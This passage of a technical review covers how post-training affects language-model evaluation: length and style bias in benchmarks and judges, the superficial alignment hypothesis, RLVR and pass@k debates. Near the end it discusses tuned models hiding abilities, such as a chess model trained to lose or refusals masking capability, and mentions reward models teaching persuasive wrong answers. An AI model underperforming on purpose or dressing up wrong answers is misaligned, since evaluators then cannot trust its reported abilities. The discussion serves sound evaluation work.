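The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the March 2024 leaderboard. GPT-4's June 2023 version rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral 7B that the company Snorkel had tuned with DPO, submitting the best of 16 answers, had led GPT-4 by 19 points with answers more than twice as long. It fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%.

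Length control is a statistical estimate, and developers can exploit it. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the poor results to the answers' short length. A penalty on the length term reduced this to 12.2%. Length control can also remove credit for useful content that makes an answer longer, such as a warning or a second solution.

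Length alone does not explain the gains from preference tuning. DPO raised the Tülu 3 models' scores on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, by 19 to 23 points. This gain could come from better content, or from formatting or tone, which the benchmark does not correct for.

Style affects human votes too. In 2024, voters on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena or Arena) ranked GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, much higher than many observers expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined some of the model's comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o mini's frequent lists and line breaks, and Claude's refusals. LMSYS, which ran the site, adjusted its ratings for length and Markdown in *Does style matter?* (2024), and the ranking changed.

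The idea is to add style to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + c · (style_A − style_B) )

Here s is a model's rating after the adjustment, and c measures how much a difference in style affects the vote. Suppose models A and B have equal adjusted ratings, but A's answers are one unit longer and c is 0.25. A will win 56% of the votes, and an unadjusted ranking would put A about 43 points ahead on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. If there are several style features, each has its own value of c.

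LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the adjustment to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. The analysis is observational, as Arena acknowledges, so it can't fully separate style from quality. If a model writes cheerful answers mainly when it has solved the problem, voters may be rewarding the solution even though the regression shows an effect of tone. A controlled test would change an answer's tone while keeping its facts the same.

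### Judges penalize tone more than errors

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran a test of that kind with a language model as the judge. They took a tuned Llama 3 8B's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They altered the answers in several ways and scored them again. For one version, they changed an important fact in every answer. For the others, they told GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers but keep all the factual claims.

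| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

If the original answers had scored 50, the answers with errors would have scored about 44 and the sarcastic ones 2. The judge may have missed many of the errors, while sarcasm is obvious throughout an answer. Either way, the rating barely helps a developer choosing between models distinguish an accurate answer from one with a serious mistake.

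Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate answers separately on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style ratings and 0.88 with correctness ratings. The style ratings may simply have followed the overall verdict, so their correlation is weaker evidence of style's influence than it looks. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

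A comparison of eight leading models is consistent with this. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's ratings, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With only eight models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 correlation is about −0.4 to 0.9.

The researchers then tested whether DPO improved anything besides the judge's ratings. They scored three SFT models before and after DPO on 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety. All three models started from Llama 3 8B, and every DPO run used UltraFeedback.

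| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in every case and more than doubled in two. World knowledge scores fell by 1 to 1.8 points, more than the margins of error, and a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed this loss. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from noise, and safety clearly improved only in the Magpie run.

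The paper's claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with knowledge, safety or instruction following is stronger than these three runs can support. Safety scores rose with Arena-Hard scores in all three, and other preference data might have affected knowledge differently. In the Tülu and OLMo releases, DPO left factual recall roughly flat or raised it. But both sets of results show that a large gain in chat ratings can come with little or no gain in knowledge.

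### Why style can be valuable

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert argues that calling RLHF "just style transfer" wrongly treats style as superficial. He gives the history book *Sapiens* as an example of how a good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He also argues that style is tied to the information itself. For instance, numbering the steps in a recipe shows their order and makes it easy to find the next one. If RLHF makes a model more enjoyable to use, Lambert counts that as real value.

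Lambert also points out that people do not always reward wordiness. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models scored very well on Chatbot Arena, which he attributes to their answers being more succinct and clever than those of other models at the time. When ratings rise because of better writing like this, readers benefit even if tuning added no new knowledge.

Lambert also claims that RLHF done well raises evaluation scores. The Llama 3 result can't support this claim because it measures only preference. Meta says, in a passage quoted by Interconnects, that preference training "greatly improved" Llama 3's reasoning and coding, but the passage gives no before-and-after scores. The Tülu and OLMo results are better evidence, since GSM8K scores improved in nine of ten comparisons. Some of that gain may come from a useful change of style, such as writing out more steps.

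Lambert also criticizes developers who tune for ratings alone. Around 2023 and 2024, several papers claimed that small tuned models could match or beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but he writes that these models did not perform as well in real use. He prefers the example of Starling Beta, a chat model that rose ten places on Chatbot Arena after PPO. Its answers also became longer, but he thinks the extra length helped readers. He adds that the Olmo 3 team passed over the versions with the highest chat ratings and chose one with better scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

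### What a higher rating supports

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots to draft letters to patients, and patients prefer one chatbot's letters 60% of the time. That is good evidence that similar patients will like its letters more, but not that the doses in the letters are right, because most patients can't check them. Correcting the rating for length and formatting wouldn't help anyone notice a wrong dose. The hospital would need a pharmacist to check letters from both chatbots.

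A preference for the clearer letters doesn't show that patients understand them better. To find out, the hospital could have each patient read one chatbot's letter, then ask them when to take each medicine. If patients answer more accurately after reading one chatbot's letters, its style has improved their understanding, which a preference vote doesn't measure directly.

A model whose rating rose because of its style may also have become more capable. In the 8B version of Tülu 3, for example, DPO raised the mathematics scores as well as the chat rating. Developers need to test style and capability separately to find out whether both changed.

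## Whether tuning adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach

A higher mathematics score after tuning does not show whether the model learned something new or now makes better use of what it already knew. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a language model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people.

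If that is right, very little training should be enough to make a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, with no preference tuning. They took 750 of the pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

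Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA could also hold a conversation even though its tuning data contained none, and adding 30 example dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of the ability.

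LIMA's result against DaVinci003 is weak evidence about RLHF because the two models started from different base models. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favor, and raters preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. Most importantly, a model can win such comparisons on style alone.

### A prompt in place of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis without changing any weights. They first looked for where tuning had changed a model's choice of words. Llama 2-Chat 7B answered 1,000 prompts, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

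The base and chat models had the same first-choice token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most between the models were mostly words that shape an answer, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the models chose the same tokens for the breed's name and the facts about its size.

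This agreement overstates what the base model could do alone, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote. Without that text, it might have repeated the question or made up another one.

A few changed tokens can also determine whether an answer is right. At the rate above, a 250-token answer contains about 20 tokens that the base model ranked below third. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a case in which the opening words "To find" turned a direct answer into a step-by-step one. The paper counts this kind of style change as superficial knowledge, but reports that the step-by-step style produces correct answers more consistently.

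Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example exchanges before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers open in a friendly tone, often list numbered points and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers comfort and better ideas.

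GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful prompts on safety. The table shows the average of the six grades.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
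| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

With the URIAL prompt, the Llama 2 70B base model scored slightly higher than the version that Meta tuned with RLHF using more than a million human comparisons. This is one of the few direct tests of a prompt against RLHF on the same base model. About 40% of the prompt's gain over the simple template came from safety, where the grade rose from 1.50 to 4.96.

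Style had a large effect on these grades. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with the restyled examples but 3.18 with plainly written ones. Its factuality grade also fell, from 4.16 to 3.56, although a few fixed examples can't have supplied the facts needed for 800 different questions. The grades don't show whether the restyled examples drew more accurate answers out of the model or GPT-4 was too generous to answers with a confident layout.

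Lin and colleagues also had people compare pairs of answers, and their judgments supported the grades. But the researchers found the open models weak at coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL, and wrote that tuning may still be necessary for such tasks.

### Format takes 100 examples, reasoning takes thousands

Mathematics is where the hypothesis does worst. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a single kind of task, such as mathematics or coding. If tuning only taught format, scores should have leveled off early. Instead, accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

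P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a number fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Each extra example helps less than the one before, but the gains don't stop early.

To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers from models tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set, which for GSM8K is about 7,500 problems.

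They also tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. They then asked GPT-4o to pick the better response to each test problem, using the prompt from the LIMA paper. It preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. An evaluation that relied on this kind of judge would suggest that 1,000 examples of good style are enough for any task.

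These results refute the claim that a small set of examples brings out everything a model can do. They don't show that SFT taught the model to solve problems it could never solve before, because the training may only have made rare successes common.

Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues looks much more like elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After SFT on older multi-step questions that taught it to recall the relevant event first, it answered 32% correctly. The SFT data contained nothing about the new events, so the extra correct answers must have come from better use of what the model already had, including better guesses.

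All of these experiments used SFT. In a later summary of his research, Raghavendra argues that preference tuning provides a weaker signal per example and works better after a little SFT has taught the model the format. That signal can then improve the model's accuracy instead of its style.

### How much information tuning has to supply

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which the two sides use differently. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights:

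C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P is a program, including any prompt, training data or extra weights it needs. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program if it starts from scratch, but only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short ones and measured those. Some programs contained a prompt, some contained examples for fine-tuning the model, and some contained a small set of added weights. The researchers compressed the text with the model itself, so predictable text took very few bits. A token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the probability is 1/1,024.

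Three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with no help. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, which is too little to contain English, arithmetic and a method for solving word problems, so almost all of that had to be in the weights already. An untrained copy of Olmo 3 7B reached 1.1% with its best program, while the pretrained copy reached 67.6% with its own.

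The last few points required much longer programs. Olmo 3 7B's base model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, the instruction-following test. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes for its best GSM8K score, about the size of a complete copy of its weights. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly changed any of these scores. In their conclusion, Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the figure at less than a kilobyte.

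Post-training counts as elicitation to the extent that it shortens the program needed to reach a score the base model could already reach. This still matters a great deal in practice, because the researchers count the length of the finished program and not the work of finding it. A six-digit safe combination contains only 20 bits of information, but someone who doesn't have it can't open the safe. Similarly, a person who types in a word problem has neither the program nor the data to search for one.

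Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, a score that no program tested with the base model reached. Both models' post-training data included training problems for GSM8K and IFEval, so part of the improvement comes from practice on the same kind of question. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT, preference tuning and RLVR.

### Reinforcement learning with a correctness check

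RLVR uses reinforcement learning, as RLHF does, but with a different reward. If RLVR raises reasoning scores far more than RLHF does, much of the difference must come from the reward.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, the company skipped SFT and trained its V3 base model using only rules that checked the answer and the format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. The 55-point gain without voting is far larger than any published RLHF gain in the earlier comparisons.

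The finished DeepSeek-R1's gains are harder to attribute to a single training method, because DeepSeek alternated SFT with reinforcement learning and used preference rewards in the last stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU, GPQA and mathematics tests. It attributes the gains on MMLU and GPQA mainly to science and technical questions, where reasoning helps.

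The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), suggests why a base model's existing ability matters so much. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's weight in the update is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single right answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4, so the next update makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, there is no right answer to reinforce. Every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

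Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, show that the SFT stage may need to contribute little to the reasoning itself. They put realistic errors into the worked solutions of GSM8K's training set, fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on them, then ran GRPO on the correct problems. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

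| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line sums with wrong answers | not given | 69.3% |
| No SFT | – | 35.0% |

Eight sums with wrong answers can't have taught the model to solve word problems, but they showed it where to put its working and its answer, which added 34 points to its score by the end of GRPO. The researchers conclude that SFT teaches form, while reinforcement learning finds the reasoning that works. The experiment covers one small model and one test, and it doesn't show whether the model learned new reasoning during GRPO or got better at using reasoning it already had.

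### What happens with hundreds of attempts

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to test whether tuning adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem in 5% of samples has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 samples, but an evaluator who samples only once would usually record a failure even though the model can solve it.

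Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

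In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models on mathematics with versions that other groups had trained only by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR models did better on one attempt, but as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128. Code and visual reasoning gave similar results, although most of the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

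In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. Adding a weak KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

A model that gets many attempts at a problem may guess the right answer without being able to solve it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they had only a handful of problems to check, and the base model had a valid solution in five of the six clear cases. The programming tests are stronger evidence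 because guessing a correct program is nearly impossible.

The base models received no solved examples in their prompts, and they often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies as a result. A better prompt would probably have helped them, which makes the result more convincing. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the RLVR models' reasoning already existed in the base models. That claim rests partly on the probabilities that a base model assigned to answers to only two AIME problems.

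SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and it did better than its base model at every k they tried. SFT may therefore teach little more than format with LIMA's examples, but extend what a model can solve when the examples contain reasoning it would hardly ever produce itself.

### Replies to the pass@k evidence

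Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes pass@256, the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely improve this figure, but it can make the model repeat itself and lose solutions to other problems.

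Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have kept almost all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and avoided much of the drop in pass@256.

The argument doesn't account for lucky successes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in eight samples about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. But the model probably solves most problems with a success in eight samples much more often than that, so the main point still holds.

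Chen and colleagues also looked for new abilities directly. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no correct answers to reinforce, these updates could only push the model away from failed approaches. Standard GRPO would ignore such groups of answers, but the researchers could train on them because they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1.

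A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 28% of the time, so some "new" successes would appear if the researchers sampled the base model again. The rise in overall pass@256 under the restricted training is better evidence, because such luck should affect both models equally.

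Another difficulty is that the contents of most base models' training data are unknown. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *EvoLM* by training more than 100 small models from scratch. After SFT, they ran PPO with a reward for correct answers. In one 4B model, accuracy on mathematics rose from 22.0% to 27.8% for a single answer and from 47.6% to 58.4% for the best of 16. But when they varied the length of PPO training on a 1B model, pass@16 fell sharply after four epochs, while the share of correct answers on the problems it could solve kept rising. Reinforcement learning can therefore appear to widen or narrow a model's abilities depending on how long it runs.

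In their results, the benefit of reinforcement learning grew as the 1B model was trained on more mathematical text before SFT. Without any of that extra text, the model could perform worse after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by making a model more reliable at the small steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now usually solves a problem that the base model would usually fail to solve in 256 attempts.

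A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, however small, so nearly any gain would look like elicitation if k, the number of sampled answers, were large enough. The line between adding an ability and eliciting an existing one is therefore partly a matter of definition. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) instead examines the model's internal representations, and concludes that RLVR changes which answers the model gives without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors. That supports elicitation for arithmetic but doesn't rule out new abilities, because a model could combine familiar steps in new ways without changing how it represents a mistake.

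The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems the base model already solves fairly often, but it may add new abilities on problems near the limit of what the model can do. The evidence fits this view, although most of it comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

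### What carries over to RLHF

RLVR rewards correct answers, so its gains aren't evidence that a preference reward would produce the same gains. Its limits are more likely to apply to RLHF, which also trains the model on answers it samples itself. The reward model can favor a correct solution only if the model samples one.

RLHF can keep training a model even when all its answers to a problem are wrong, because the reward model still gives them different scores. This could help if raters prefer the answers that come closest to a solution, but if they prefer the ones that sound most confident, the model will learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive.

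Few researchers have run the repeated-sampling test on preference tuning. Olmo 3's AIME comparison stopped at 32 attempts and Anthropic's 2022 coding experiment at 100, too few to rule out that the starting models could solve the same problems. But in Anthropic's experiment, a good prompt removed the RLHF model's lead. Together with the URIAL comparison, this result favors the view that RLHF makes existing abilities easier to reach over the view that it adds new ones, though there is much less data on this question for RLHF than for RLVR.

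### Testing the base model

If tuning mostly changes how easily a model shows its abilities, it can also hide them. Suppose developers reward a chess model for giving its trainer a hard game and penalize it for winning. The tuned model may become a stronger player, since losing narrowly takes a good understanding of the position, but it will lose every game. An evaluator who counted its wins would conclude that it couldn't play well.

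Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat 70B declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, though the base model could suggest one when given the URIAL prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues left Llama 3 8B Instruct out of their experiment on recent news because it did poorly, which they attributed to its strong training to refuse. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't help with a cyberattack if someone trained the refusals away.

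One proposed precaution is to test the base model as well, but a base model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It may play its best chess when the prompt looks like a published game record, and much worse when a user asks for a move in conversation. Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K jumped to 72.2% with a 545-byte program, which shows how much testing with plain questions can understate a base model's ability.

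Formatting errors matter more on long tasks. If a model has to issue 100 commands to repair a program and uses the right format 98% of the time, it will finish without a formatting error only 13% of the time. More sampling helps, but on a task that takes hours, hundreds of attempts may cost too much. A low score from a base model on such a task could mean that it can't program or that it can't keep to the format.

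A fairer test is to fine-tune a copy of the model to do the task as well as it can, without training it to refuse. A small amount of data should be enough to correct the format of its answers, judging by the 100 examples that Raghavendra and colleagues used and the eight that Misra and colleagues used. But accuracy in mathematics and coding kept rising with thousands of examples, so an evaluator who stops after a hundred may still underestimate what a determined user could get from the same weights.
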